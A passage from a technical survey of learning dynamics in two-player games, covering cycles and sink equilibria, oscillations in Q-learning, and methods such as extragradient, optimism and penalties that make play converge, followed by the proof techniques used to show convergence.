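and no other arc leaves any of these six profiles. The other 12 arcs start at the three bad cells. From (1, 2), for example, Row gains by moving to 2 or 3, and Column gains by moving to 1 or 3. Nothing leads back to (1, 2). The six-profile cycle is therefore the game's only sink equilibrium. In Jordan's game the two profiles outside the cycle, HTH and THT, similarly have arcs only leading out.

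Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle with no outgoing arcs always attracts nearby play, whatever the weights on its arcs. Part of the reason is that play can't leave such a cycle. Under the continuous-time version of fictitious play, which they call best-response dynamics, players almost always switch one at a time, and only along arcs. At each profile on the cycle, the only profitable change leads to the next profile.

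It is harder to show that nearby runs all approach the same rhythm. For cycles of more than four profiles, the proof shows that the time spent at each profile grows without limit and that one pattern of relative times comes to dominate. "Attracts" here refers only to runs near the cycle. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every run ends up there, and a game may have several sink equilibria.

### A test for any cycle

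Many cycles have outgoing arcs, and whether those cycles are stable depends on the payoffs. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test for these cycles too. They call a sequence of profiles stable if all runs from a whole region of starting points follow it forever and approach the same long-run pattern.

The test tracks each action's score, the same running total that regularised learners keep. Let w be the list of all the scores. While the players stay at profile p, the scores rise at constant rates u(p). Suppose that the next player to switch will move from action a to action b, and that the arc for this change has weight W. The switch happens when b's score catches up, after a time

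τ = (wₐ − w_b) / W,

and by then the scores are w + τu(p). Since τ is itself a linear function of w, the whole step amounts to multiplying w by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices for all the arcs gives a single matrix for one lap.

The cycle is stable if this matrix has one real eigenvalue λ that is larger in absolute value than all the others, and if scores in the direction of its eigenvector produce the cycle, with a positive time at every profile. Such a λ is always greater than 1, so each lap takes about λ times as long as the last. Conversely, every stable cycle meets these conditions, except that in borderline cases the time at a profile may be zero. For Shapley's original payoffs, λ is θ⁶ ≈ 9.9 and the next largest eigenvalue is 1, so the cycle meets the conditions even with ties.

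A computer can run the test in time polynomial in the number of actions and the length of the sequence, but only after someone proposes a cycle to test. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open how hard it is to find a stable cycle or to determine whether a game has one.

Cycles of four profiles, such as the one in matching pennies, are a special case. The matrix for one lap returns the score differences to their starting values. In continuous time every lap takes equally long, so each new lap changes the average less, and the average converges. No loop attracts play from neighbouring loops, which is the recurrence found in zero-sum games. Every two-player, two-action game whose graph is a cycle is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. By contrast, Krishna and Sjöström showed in 1998 that if fictitious play in a two-player game with a fully mixed equilibrium follows a periodic sequence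 of more than four profiles, its average does not converge.

### Why two different dynamics agree

Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sequence is stable under the replicator dynamics exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics, even though strategies change smoothly under the first and jump under the second.

Best-response dynamics and replicator dynamics can use the same scores. Best-response dynamics always play the top-scoring action, while replicator dynamics weight each action by the exponential of its score, so an action 10 points behind the leader has a probability below 0.005%. The two rules differ noticeably only around a switch, when two scores are close. On a stable cycle, the gaps between scores grow by a factor of λ every lap but the switches don't take any longer, so the two paths become harder to tell apart.

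The converse relies on the same volume preservation that underlies recurrence. Because volume is preserved, a region of runs cannot shrink onto a single bounded loop. If all the runs in the region approach one pattern, their scores must therefore grow without limit, and the same comparison applies.

This agreement suggests that the game produces such cycles, rather than one particular learning rule. The cycles have no fixed period, because players stay near each profile longer each time. Anyone who watches for only a few thousand rounds could therefore mistake a long stay for convergence.

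### Irregular play in large random games

Learning in games with many actions often doesn't produce a regular cycle. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated two-player games with 50 actions per player and payoffs drawn from a normal distribution. A parameter Γ set the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 in a zero-sum game to 0 when they were uncorrelated. Both players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists have fitted to human behaviour. At each step, the rule shrinks each action's score by a fraction α and adds the action's current expected payoff. The probability of playing an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its score, with β = 0.01.

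The strategies usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short (large α), and usually failed to settle when payoffs were unrelated and memory was long. Between these extremes, Galla and Farmer found limit cycles, chaotic motion, and runs that wandered for a long time and then suddenly settled. The most complex chaos occurred in games that were competitive but not zero-sum (Γ ≈ −0.6), with almost perfect memory, and they say they don't know why. In one such run, an action's probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷² between bursts of heavy use.

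In very large games, for a given Γ, stability depends only on the ratio α/β. This ratio also determines how strongly players respond to payoffs. Once play settles, an action's score equals its payoff divided by α, so its probability is proportional to exp((β/α) × payoff). Fast forgetting stabilises play partly by keeping both players close to an even mix, which is generally not the equilibrium.

A follow-up, *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), found that complex behaviour becomes more likely as the number of players grows. This behaviour is cycles or chaos in competitive games, and many possible resting points in games where the players' interests align.

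### Oscillations in Q-learning

These models assume full-information feedback. Q-learners get only bandit feedback, which can cause oscillations even in a game whose preference graph has no cycle.

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied two independent Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect; a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Defecting is always better, so every path in the graph ends at mutual defection. After each round, an agent updates its estimate Q for the action it took by

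Q ← Q + 0.01 × (reward + γ × highest Q − Q),

and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of Q. The discount factor γ sets how much the agent values its expected future reward.

With γ = 0, runs settled at a point where both agents cooperate about 23% of the time. The rate stays above zero because this choice rule always leaves some randomness. With γ = 0.8, a run that started at cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48 stayed nearly still for about 70,000 steps before it began to oscillate permanently. Another run started at 0.9 and 0.7, and its agents seemed to have learned to cooperate. This lasted for about two million steps, then the run went through the same nearly still phase and into the same oscillation.

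The cycle occurs because an agent rarely updates its estimate of an action it rarely takes. Suppose agent 2 almost always defects. Agent 1 adapts and cooperates about 27% of the time, which raises the value of both of agent 2's actions. Agent 2's estimate for defection adjusts quickly, but its estimate for cooperation lags far behind, so behavior seems not to change for a long time. When the estimate for cooperation catches up, agent 2 cooperates more. Agent 1's estimate for defection then rises faster than its estimate for cooperation, so it almost stops cooperating, and the roles reverse.

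In a deterministic model of the average update, the resting point loses its stability when the discount factor γ is about 0.75, and a stable limit cycle appears around it. Earlier models, which implicitly assumed that agents update all their estimates at every step, predicted convergence within a few hundred steps. Goll and colleagues acknowledge that including a discount factor in a single-state game is debatable. They recommend watching all the Q-values as well as the policy, because a slow drift in one of them may be the only sign that a quiet phase will end.

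Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, found a case where the cycle does come from the game. Players choose positions on a line and divide a resource that is spread along it. At each point, a player's share depends on how close it is compared with the others, and a parameter σ, its reach, sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. The payoffs always add up to the same total. With Gaussian influence, N players who follow their payoff gradients settle together at the resource's mean position if

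σ > √((N − 2)/(N − 1)) × σ_B,

where σ_B is the standard deviation of the resource.

For two players the right-hand side is zero, so the shared position is always locally stable. A constant-sum game is therefore not enough to make two learners cycle. Three players facing a resource with two peaks, separated by half the length of the line, stopped sharing a position when σ fell below 0.189 and began chasing one another around the line when it fell below 0.158. At σ = 0.125, 97% of 10,000 random starts ended in a cycle. At σ = 0.05 none did, because two players had settled at one peak and the third at the other.

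Lovett and Fu then replaced gradient ascent with independent Q-learning. Each agent saw only its own position on an 11-point grid and could move left, move right or stay. The learning rate was 0.05, the discount factor 0.5, the softmax temperature 0.5 and the chance of a random move 10%. They ran 100 trials of 4,000 steps for each value of σ, and the agents kept their estimates from one trial to the next. Three agents stopped sharing a position at σ ≈ 0.169 instead of 0.189. At σ = 0.15 they oscillated persistently, as the gradient learners had.

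### What no uncoupled rule can do

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning rule in a large class always finds the equilibrium, because the players don't know each other's payoffs. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) summarizes the result as showing that no uncoupled learning dynamics can converge to all Nash equilibria in a way that withstands small perturbations. In 2023, Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove proved that for some games, no continuous rule that maps the current mixed strategies to the next ones reaches equilibrium from every starting point. Their result holds regardless of what the players know.

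Neither theorem rules out success in a narrower class, such as two-player zero-sum games. In So and Ma's analysis, which mixed equilibria simple uncoupled rules can learn depends on the game's Jacobian J, a matrix that records how each player's payoff gradient changes as the players' strategies change. A player's expected payoff is linear in its own mixed strategy, so its gradient doesn't depend on that strategy, and the diagonal blocks of J are zero. The eigenvalues of J therefore add up to zero. If one has a negative real part, which pulls play toward the equilibrium, another has a positive real part, which pushes play away. At best, all the eigenvalues are purely imaginary and play circles the equilibrium.

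An equilibrium is uniformly stable, as So and Ma define it, if the eigenvalues stay imaginary however each player rescales or skews its own gradient, as long as the player still moves in a direction that improves its payoff.

| Game | Eigenvalues of J at the mixed equilibrium | Uniformly stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | ±i | yes |
| Both players want to match | ±1 | no |
| Shapley's game | real parts of +1/2 and −1/2 | no |

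When every point near an equilibrium meets this condition, the players can get as close to it as they like by moving a small step each round towards a smoothed best response, which is a best response with some randomness added. Getting closer requires less smoothing and smaller steps, and the error shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds. If the equilibrium itself fails the condition, some smoothed best-response rules are unstable near it at any step size once the smoothing is slight enough.

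So and Ma also prove that an equilibrium in a uniformly stable region is collectively rational in the sense that, if we ignore the part of each player's payoff that the player can't influence, no small joint change makes everyone better off. Mixed equilibria that lack this property are therefore the ones that simple learners may fail to reach. It is still unknown whether learners leave such an equilibrium in a direction that benefits them all.

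### Is the cycle a failure or the answer?

Researchers who use learning to compute equilibria naturally see a cycle as a failure. Goll and colleagues call Q-learning's complex dynamics more "a bug than a feature" when it is used this way, though they would consider the same dynamics worth studying in a model of how people or animals learn. The case for equilibrium is strongest in zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. A player in a cycle has no such guarantee. Cycles are also predictable. Anyone who noticed the 463-round run in Shapley's game could exploit it, and Galla and Farmer point out that a careful observer could learn to predict an opponent on a limit cycle. A cycle may therefore last only as long as both players keep using a crude rule.

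The opposing view is that a theory of play should predict what players do. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed in 2019 that the meaning of a game lies in the stable outcomes of its dynamics, which may be equilibria or something more complicated. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer had already written in 1995 that the cycle in Shapley's game was "a much better candidate for the 'solution'" than its unstable equilibrium. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins later used the time average of the cycle as a numerical prediction for players who give more weight to recent rounds. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite laboratory experiments that support this prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2011 that, in a family of games with the structure of Jordan's, players can also earn arbitrarily more on the cycle than at equilibrium.

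That last argument doesn't apply to two-player zero-sum games, where no outcome is better than equilibrium for both sides. The predictive argument is also stronger for some cycles than for others. The cycle in Shapley's game follows from the order of the payoffs and appears under several learning rules, so we can reasonably treat it as a prediction about the game. The oscillation in the prisoner's dilemma disappears when the discount factor is zero, and Goll and colleagues say that batch updates or adjusted learning rates can also reduce it, so it depends more on the learners than on the game.

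## Which changes to the learning rule make play settle?

Averaging policies over training is enough to compute an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but agents trained for deployment play their final policy, the last iterate, so the learning rule itself has to stop the cycling. Deploying the average is awkward with neural networks because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. Playing the average policy requires storing old copies and drawing one at random before each game, or training another network to imitate them all. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, add that an average reacts slowly if the game changes, because outdated rounds still count. Magnetic mirror descent, a method presented in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022), avoids averaging over past policies.

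### Looking one step ahead

Plain gradient play on the payoff xy multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²) in every round. Under extragradient, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, each player first works out a trial step, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using the slopes at the trial point. The trial point is (x + ηy, y − ηx), so the real step is

x ← x + η(y − ηx) = (1 − η²)x + ηy,

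y ← y − η(x + ηy) = (1 − η²)y − ηx.

The cross terms cancel as before, so each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √((1 − η²)² + η²) = √(1 − η² + η⁴). For η = 0.1 this is about 0.995. At that rate, extragradient brings the players ten times closer to equilibrium in 463 rounds, the same number that plain gradient play takes to move them ten times further away.

The difference comes from the small term −η²x. When Even leans towards heads, Odd is about to move towards tails. Even responds to where Odd is going, so it gives up a little of its lean each round, here 1%, and Odd does the same. This damps the oscillation, as friction does for a mass on a spring.

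Extragradient needs payoffs at the trial strategies as well as at the real ones. Popov's optimistic gradient method (1980) uses memory instead. Each player assumes that the opponent's latest movement will continue, so Even responds to y + (y − y′), where y′ is Odd's strategy in the previous round:

x ← x + η(2y − y′), y ← y − η(2x − x′).

Odd's latest movement was roughly −ηx, so the same inward pull appears. To find the exact factor, write the pair as the complex number x + iy and suppose that each round multiplies it by λ. The rule then requires

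λ² = (1 − 2iη)λ + iη.

The larger root has absolute value √((1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2), which is also about 0.995 for η = 0.1. The other root has absolute value about 0.1, so its contribution becomes negligible within a few rounds.

With small steps, both methods remove a fraction of about η²/2 of the distance to equilibrium per round, so a step ten times smaller makes convergence a hundred times slower. Away from the edges of the strategy square, extragradient converges fastest at η ≈ 0.71 and stops converging at η = 1, while the optimistic method converges fastest at η = 0.5 and stops converging at about 0.58. In games whose payoffs change periodically, extragradient can still settle, while the optimistic method can fail to.

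*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) derives exact conditions for convergence in larger games, ignoring the limits on probabilities. A larger payoff matrix produces several rotations at different speeds, and a single step size suits them less well as the ratio κ of the fastest speed to the slowest grows. For large κ, the best factor per round is about 1 − 2/κ² for extragradient and 1 − 1/(6κ²) for the simultaneous optimistic method with equal settings for both players. For κ = 10, these factors are about 0.98 and 0.998.

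Zhang and Yu also examine momentum, which adds part of a player's previous movement to its next one. When players update simultaneously, momentum never produces convergence in these games. When they alternate, it can, but only if at least one player's momentum is negative, so that the player partly undoes its last movement. Common neural-network optimisers use positive momentum by default, so their default settings don't meet this condition.

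### Friction from a penalty

Friction can also be added directly. Suppose that each player pays a penalty for leaning away from an even mix, τx²/2 for Even and τy²/2 for Odd. Gradient play becomes

x ← (1 − ητ)x + ηy, y ← (1 − ητ)y − ηx,

and the squared distance is multiplied by (1 − ητ)² + η². This is below 1 exactly when η(1 + τ²) < 2τ. A penalty of strength τ = η gives the same update as extragradient in this game.

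| Rule, with η = 0.1 | Factor per round | Rounds for a tenfold change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.0050 | 463, outward |
| Penalty, τ = 0.05 | 1.00001 | about 184,000, outward |
| Penalty, τ = 0.1 | 0.9950 | 463, inward |
| Extragradient | 0.9950 | 463, inward |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.9949 | 454, inward |
| Penalty, τ = 0.5 | 0.9552 | 50, inward |

A strong penalty looks best in the table only because the equilibrium of matching pennies is an even mix. If a match on heads pays Even 3 instead of 1, both players should choose heads a third of the time. But with τ = 0.5 they settle at 40% for Even and 30% for Odd, where the duality gap is 0.20. A weaker penalty reduces this bias but requires smaller steps. With τ = 0.1, the resting point is about 35% and 32% and the gap is 0.044, but play settles there only if η is below about 0.088, so a step of 0.1 is now too large.

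In reinforcement learning, the damping that makes play settle usually comes from randomness. An entropy bonus rewards a policy for staying random, and a Q-learner that picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T) explores more when T is larger. In continuous time, near the equilibrium of matching pennies, exploration at rate T has the same effect as a penalty of strength τ = T. Play settles at a quantal response equilibrium, where each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff divided by T. With the modified payoffs and T = 0.5, this equilibrium is again at about 40% and 30%. As T goes to zero, the quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

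*Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain et al., 2025) gives a condition for how much exploration is enough to make play settle. For two players, continuous-time Q-learning converges to a single resting point from any start if each player's T exceeds δ, the largest factor by which the sum of the two payoff matrices can stretch a vector. In a zero-sum game the matrices sum to zero, so any positive T is enough. In Shapley's game, δ is 2. At T = 2, the best action is at most 1.65 times as likely as the worst, so both players choose almost at random. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Linearising the dynamics around the equilibrium of Shapley's game shows that nearby play returns to it once T exceeds 1/6.

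The "any positive T" result also assumes continuous time. At T = 0.01, the pair circles the equilibrium of matching pennies about 37 times before it is ten times closer to it. With discrete updates Q ← (1 − α)Q + α × payoff, play near that equilibrium settles only if α(1 + 1/T²) < 2, so T = 0.1 requires a learning rate below about 0.02. The model also updates the estimates for all actions in every round. Goll and colleagues showed that this assumption can hide oscillations that occur when each agent updates only the estimate for the action it took.

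The players can remove the bias in two ways. They can gradually lower the penalty, or they can keep its strength fixed and penalise distance from a reference strategy, which they periodically replace with their current one. In the modified game with τ = 0.5, each replacement divides the resting point's distance from equilibrium by √10, or about 3.2. Perolat and colleagues used the second approach in 2022 to train an agent for the board game Stratego.

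Zhang and Stella object that someone then has to choose the strength of the penalty and the timing of the replacements, which is hard when payoffs are unknown or changing. Solving one penalised game after another can also be slow. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) reports that three competing algorithms failed even after an extensive search over their settings, and attributes this to slow and unstable nested optimisation.

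Simple damping nevertheless seems to work well in practice. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) trained agents for a card game with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. Without an entropy bonus, the policies became steadily less random. Final performance was best with a bonus weight of 0.05 and worse with too much entropy.

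*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO with specialised deep-learning methods, including some based on fictitious play. Across more than 7,000 training runs in five large games, the specialised methods did not outperform the generic ones on exact exploitability. This weakens the case for elaborate averaging schemes, but it doesn't establish that damping explains this result.

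### Changing speed at the right moment

Plain gradient play still spirals outward when one player learns more slowly than the other. If the payoff is xy and the players' step sizes in a round are α and β, the area of a small patch of starting points grows by a factor of 1 + αβ. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025) uses this to show that plain gradient play doesn't converge in this game under any schedule of non-negative steps fixed in advance. The paper gets convergence by making some of the steps negative.

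Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso found another way to make play settle in 2002, with a principle they called "win or learn fast" (WoLF). A player learns slowly while winning and quickly while losing, where winning means earning more than an equilibrium strategy would earn against the opponent's current strategy. In matching pennies, Even is winning when xy is positive and Odd when it is negative.

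Each player is losing while it moves towards an even mix and winning while it moves away. Because it learns faster when losing, it approaches its equilibrium strategy quickly and slows down after passing it. With very small steps, each quarter turn multiplies the pair's distance from equilibrium by the square root of the slow rate divided by the fast rate. If the fast rate is twice the slow one, a full turn reduces that distance to a quarter of what it was. The area argument doesn't apply because the rates depend on where the players are.

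To follow this rule exactly, a player has to know what an equilibrium strategy would earn. Bowling and Veloso's practical version uses the player's own average strategy instead, which works well when that average is near equilibrium.

The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which Zhang and Stella apply to learning agents, change speed in a similar way without such a comparison. An action gains weight in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's current average, even if the player hardly uses it. In matching pennies this reduces to

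dx/dt = y(1 − |x|)² when Even is moving away from an even mix,

dx/dt = y(1 + |x|)² when Even is moving back,

with the corresponding rule for Odd. The two speeds become more alike as x approaches zero, so the damping fades near equilibrium and the distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. In exchange, the dynamics have no bias and no penalty to tune. If the payoffs are noisy, Zhang and Stella prove that play ends up within a band around equilibrium whose width depends on the noise.

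For Markov games, some theorists have combined an entropy bonus with very different learning rates for the two players. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) instead aims for symmetric rules, where both players learn in the same way. Symmetric rules are a good fit for independent agents because unequal rates require someone to decide which agent learns more slowly.

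### Why a long memory slows convergence

Multiplicative weights also has an optimistic version, which counts the latest payoffs twice. Its regret is very low, and with small steps it converges to the equilibrium if there is only one. But *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) shows that convergence can take arbitrarily long, even in a game with two actions per player. The table gives the amount Row pays Column, where δ is a small positive number.

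| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row: 2 | 0 | 1 |

For δ = 0.01, Row plays action 1 about 99% of the time in equilibrium, and Column plays it about 49.5% of the time. Suppose both players start with an even mix. Column initially does better with action 2 and moves towards it, so Row moves almost entirely to action 1. Action 1 is now better for Column, but by at most δ per round, so Column takes on the order of 1/δ rounds to return to it. Meanwhile, the running total for Row's action 1 increases its lead over the total for action 2.

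When Column reaches its equilibrium strategy, Row should start to reduce action 1. But Row's strategy depends on the totals, and cancelling action 1's accumulated lead takes about another 1/δ rounds. Meanwhile, Column keeps moving and overshoots. Cai and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently small δ, the duality gap is still above a fixed constant after a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. The players then cycle again in smaller loops. In the simulation with δ = 0.01, Row came so close to playing action 1 with certainty that the computation needed 1,000 digits of precision.

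The proof covers optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader rules with several standard penalties and a constant step size. In experiments with an adaptive step size, the loops became smaller but took longer. Cai and colleagues conjecture that decreasing the step size doesn't solve the problem.

The optimistic gradient method avoids this problem because it updates the current strategy and clips the result to the allowed range. Once a strategy is at the edge of that range, the method keeps no record of further evidence for the same action. The same difference may explain why regret matching performs much worse in poker programs than a variant called regret matching⁺, even though their regret guarantees are similar. Regret matching⁺ discards old evidence more easily than regret matching, which keeps long-running totals.

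A method can therefore converge quickly in one game and still have a poor guarantee over all games. The optimistic gradient method converges geometrically in matching pennies, but its guarantee across all games of a given size is only 1/√T, because the geometric factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. The next table lists guarantees across all games of a given size, mostly taken from the survey in the 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues. They apply to full-information feedback, with T rounds and at most d actions per player, and constants are omitted.

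| Rule | Last iterate's duality gap | Does it hold at every round? |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient or optimistic gradient | poly(d)/√T | yes |
| The same with anchoring | poly(d)/T | yes |
| Extragradient with a fixed entropy bonus | log d × log T / T | no, only at a T chosen in advance |
| Penalty that shrinks over time | about 1/T^(1/4) | yes |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | no bound in d and T alone | – |
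| Playing the running average | log d / T | yes |

Anchoring pulls each new strategy slightly back towards the starting point, by an amount that shrinks over time. The third column matters because a guarantee for a single round is easy to obtain. The players could use any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds, then play the average of their earlier strategies in round T.

### Playing the average

The method in the last row of the table, from the same 2025 paper, turns the average iterate of one rule into the last iterate of another. Each player privately runs an ordinary learning rule but plays the running average of that rule's strategies. However, the private rule requires payoffs against the opponent's private strategy, which the opponent did not play.

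The players can recover these payoffs because expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. If ūₜ is the list of payoffs that a player observes in round t, the missing list is

uₜ = t × ūₜ − (u₁ + … + uₜ₋₁).

Suppose Odd's private strategies in the first two rounds are y = 0.4 and y = −0.2. Odd plays 0.4 in the first round and the average of the two, 0.1, in the second. Even sees that heads is worth 0.4 and then 0.1, and computes 2 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2, which is what heads would have earned against Odd's second private strategy. The private strategies therefore change exactly as they would if the players were using them against each other.

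Combining this with optimistic multiplicative weights, whose last iterate can be so slow to converge, gives a duality gap of at most 2(ln d₁ + ln d₂)/T. Here the players have d₁ and d₂ actions, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the step size is 1/2. Going from two actions each to a thousand multiplies the bound by only about ten. With bandit feedback the players have to estimate the payoff lists, and *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that no uncoupled rule can then guarantee a last-iterate rate better than T^(−1/4).

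The reduction doesn't help with neural networks, since the agents still have to compute and play an average. It also requires both players to use it. If Odd does something else, Even's recovered payoffs no longer correspond to any strategy of Odd's. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player track its total regret and switch to a standard no-regret rule if that total grows faster than log T, which can't happen when both players follow the procedure.

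### Optimism without smoothing

Optimism can also make average strategies converge faster without making the strategies themselves settle. *Optimism Without Regularization* applies optimism to fictitious play, so each player best-responds to the opponent's past actions with the latest one counted twice. The paper proves that total regret then stays below a constant in every two-action zero-sum game with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. The average strategies therefore approach equilibrium at rate 1/T, where T is the number of rounds.

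In matching pennies, if both players start with heads and keep their current action when indifferent, play soon repeats every eight rounds, with two rounds at each of the four pairs of actions. The total regret is exactly 2 after every round, so after T rounds the players' average strategies have a gap of 2/T. The strategies they actually play have a gap of 2 in every round, because both players always choose a pure action.

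For larger games, the evidence is experimental. After 10,000 rounds of a 50-action version of rock-paper-scissors, the average regret over 100 random starts was 2.5 with optimism and 242.7 without it. In random games with 50 actions, it was 13.0 with optimism and 177.0 without it. Taking turns does not replace optimism here, because alternating fictitious play has regret of at least order √T in matching pennies for nearly all starting points.

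### A longer look ahead

Extragradient normally uses the same step size for the trial and real updates, but the two can differ. With a trial step ξ and a real step η, each round on the payoff xy multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √((1 − ηξ)² + η²). The trial step acts like a penalty of strength ξ, but it introduces no bias because the pull comes from the opponent's expected response. With η = 0.1 and ξ = 5, the distance nearly halves every round.

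*Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to multiplicative weights. Each player takes a trial step large enough to produce something close to a best response to the opponent's last strategy. Both players then make a small real update, each as if the opponent were about to play the response from the opponent's trial step. The paper proves convergence to a unique equilibrium but gives no rate. In its experiments, the method converged about ten times faster than optimistic multiplicative weights in small games and sometimes hundreds of times faster in large ones.

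A trial step can also be too long. If Even expects Odd to play an exact best response, Even moves towards a 50-50 mix at full speed, however slightly it favours one action, then overshoots and turns back. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* reports this kind of stalling in rock-paper-scissors, where the method stopped improving at an accuracy of 0.01 with η = 0.1. The paper therefore uses a very large ξ to get near the equilibrium and a smaller ξ afterwards. For games with a unique equilibrium, it proves that the duality gap then shrinks geometrically, at a rate that depends on the game.

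In the experiments, the players switched to ξ = 100 if the gap had not fallen for 200 rounds. After the switch, the method overtook the optimistic gradient method in large versions of rock-paper-scissors. In random games with 101 actions, the switch never happened, and the method did about as well as the optimistic gradient method. It also did better in the game where optimistic multiplicative weights gets stuck, which suggests that looking far ahead helps players forget.

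The drawback is that a player's regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run if the trial steps count as rounds of actual play. This happens from some starting points in matching pennies. No one yet knows whether any rule can guarantee that the duality gap converges geometrically at a rate that depends only on the number of actions.

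## How is convergence of two learners proved?

Proofs that two learners converge mostly use seven methods, which differ in what they assume about the game and the learners. They also differ in what they prove, which may be that the current strategies converge, that their averages converge, or only that play converges to a region around an equilibrium. Other methods deal with non-convergence. Volume and recurrence arguments show that some learners never settle, and an eigenvalue test shows when a cycle attracts play.

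### Adding up the regrets

The shortest proof uses the earlier identity that, in zero-sum games, the duality gap of the average strategies equals the players' summed regret divided by the number of rounds, T. The rest of the proof bounds the regret.

For multiplicative weights, the regret bound comes from tracking the total weight W of a player's d actions. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every action starts with weight 1, and each round multiplies an action's weight by e raised to ε times its payoff. If the best fixed action would have earned B in total, its weight after T rounds is e^(εB), so ln W is at least εB. But ln W starts at ln d, and one can show that each round adds at most ε times the player's expected payoff plus ε²/8. If the player earned E in total, then

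εB ≤ ln d + εE + ε²T/8, and so B − E ≤ (ln d)/ε + εT/8.

With two actions and T = 10,000, the best choice of ε is about 0.0235, which limits each player's regret to 58.9. The two regrets add up to at most 118, so the average strategies have a gap of at most 0.012.

The bound on each player's regret holds whatever the opponent does, so the players can use different rules as long as both have low regret. The method also works with bandit feedback, where Hait and colleagues note that standard no-regret algorithms bring the players' average strategies to equilibrium at the best possible rate, 1/√T.

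The bound applies to the players' average strategies, not to the strategies they are currently playing. Suppose two players use ε = 0.0235 in matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and start slightly away from an even mix. Over 10,000 rounds, they circle the equilibrium about 19 times and end up about twice as far from it as they began, even though the bound for their averages stays close to 0.012.

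### A quantity that always falls

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that decreases along every path until the system reaches its target. In zero-sum games, the duality gap itself is one for best-response dynamics, the continuous-time relative of fictitious play. Each player's strategy moves straight towards its current best response:

dx/dt = b − x, dy/dt = c − y,

where b is the row player's best response to y and c is the column player's best response to x. If A is the table of the row player's payoffs, the gap is V = bᵀAy − xᵀAc. As long as b and c stay the same,

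dV/dt = bᵀA(c − y) − (b − x)ᵀAc = −bᵀAy + xᵀAc = −V.

The term bᵀAc cancels because one player's gain is the other's loss. When a player's best response changes, the old and new actions are tied, so the gap V doesn't jump. V therefore shrinks as e^(−t) from any start. Hofbauer and Sorin (2006), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games*, prove that V falls at least this fast when each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy. Since V can reach zero only if the game has a value, their argument also proves von Neumann's theorem.

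In fictitious play, a player's average after round n moves a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the way towards the latest best response. Because these steps shrink, n rounds correspond to about t = ln n units of time in the best-response dynamics. A gap that shrinks as e^(−t) in those dynamics therefore shrinks as 1/n when time is counted in rounds. Christopher Harris proved this rate for continuous-time fictitious play in 1998.

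Julia Robinson proved in 1951, by induction on the size of the payoff table, that the averages under ordinary fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. The Lyapunov function gives a shorter proof. The continuous dynamics bring the gap below any chosen level within a time that depends on the level but not on the starting point. As the steps of fictitious play shrink, its path follows the continuous path ever more closely over any window of that length, so its gap also ends up below that level. Like the regret method, this proof applies only to the averages, not to current play.

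### How fast is fictitious play?

Continuous time gives the wrong rate for the discrete process. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026), Harris claimed that fictitious play would converge as fast in rounds as in continuous time, but it turned out to be slower. The paper proves a discrete version of dV/dt = −V, in which a step of size η multiplies the gap by exactly 1 − η if both best responses remain best responses after the step. With η = 1/(n + 1), the gap times the number of rounds then stays constant. This product can rise only when a best response changes, because the players overshoot the point where the change should have happened.

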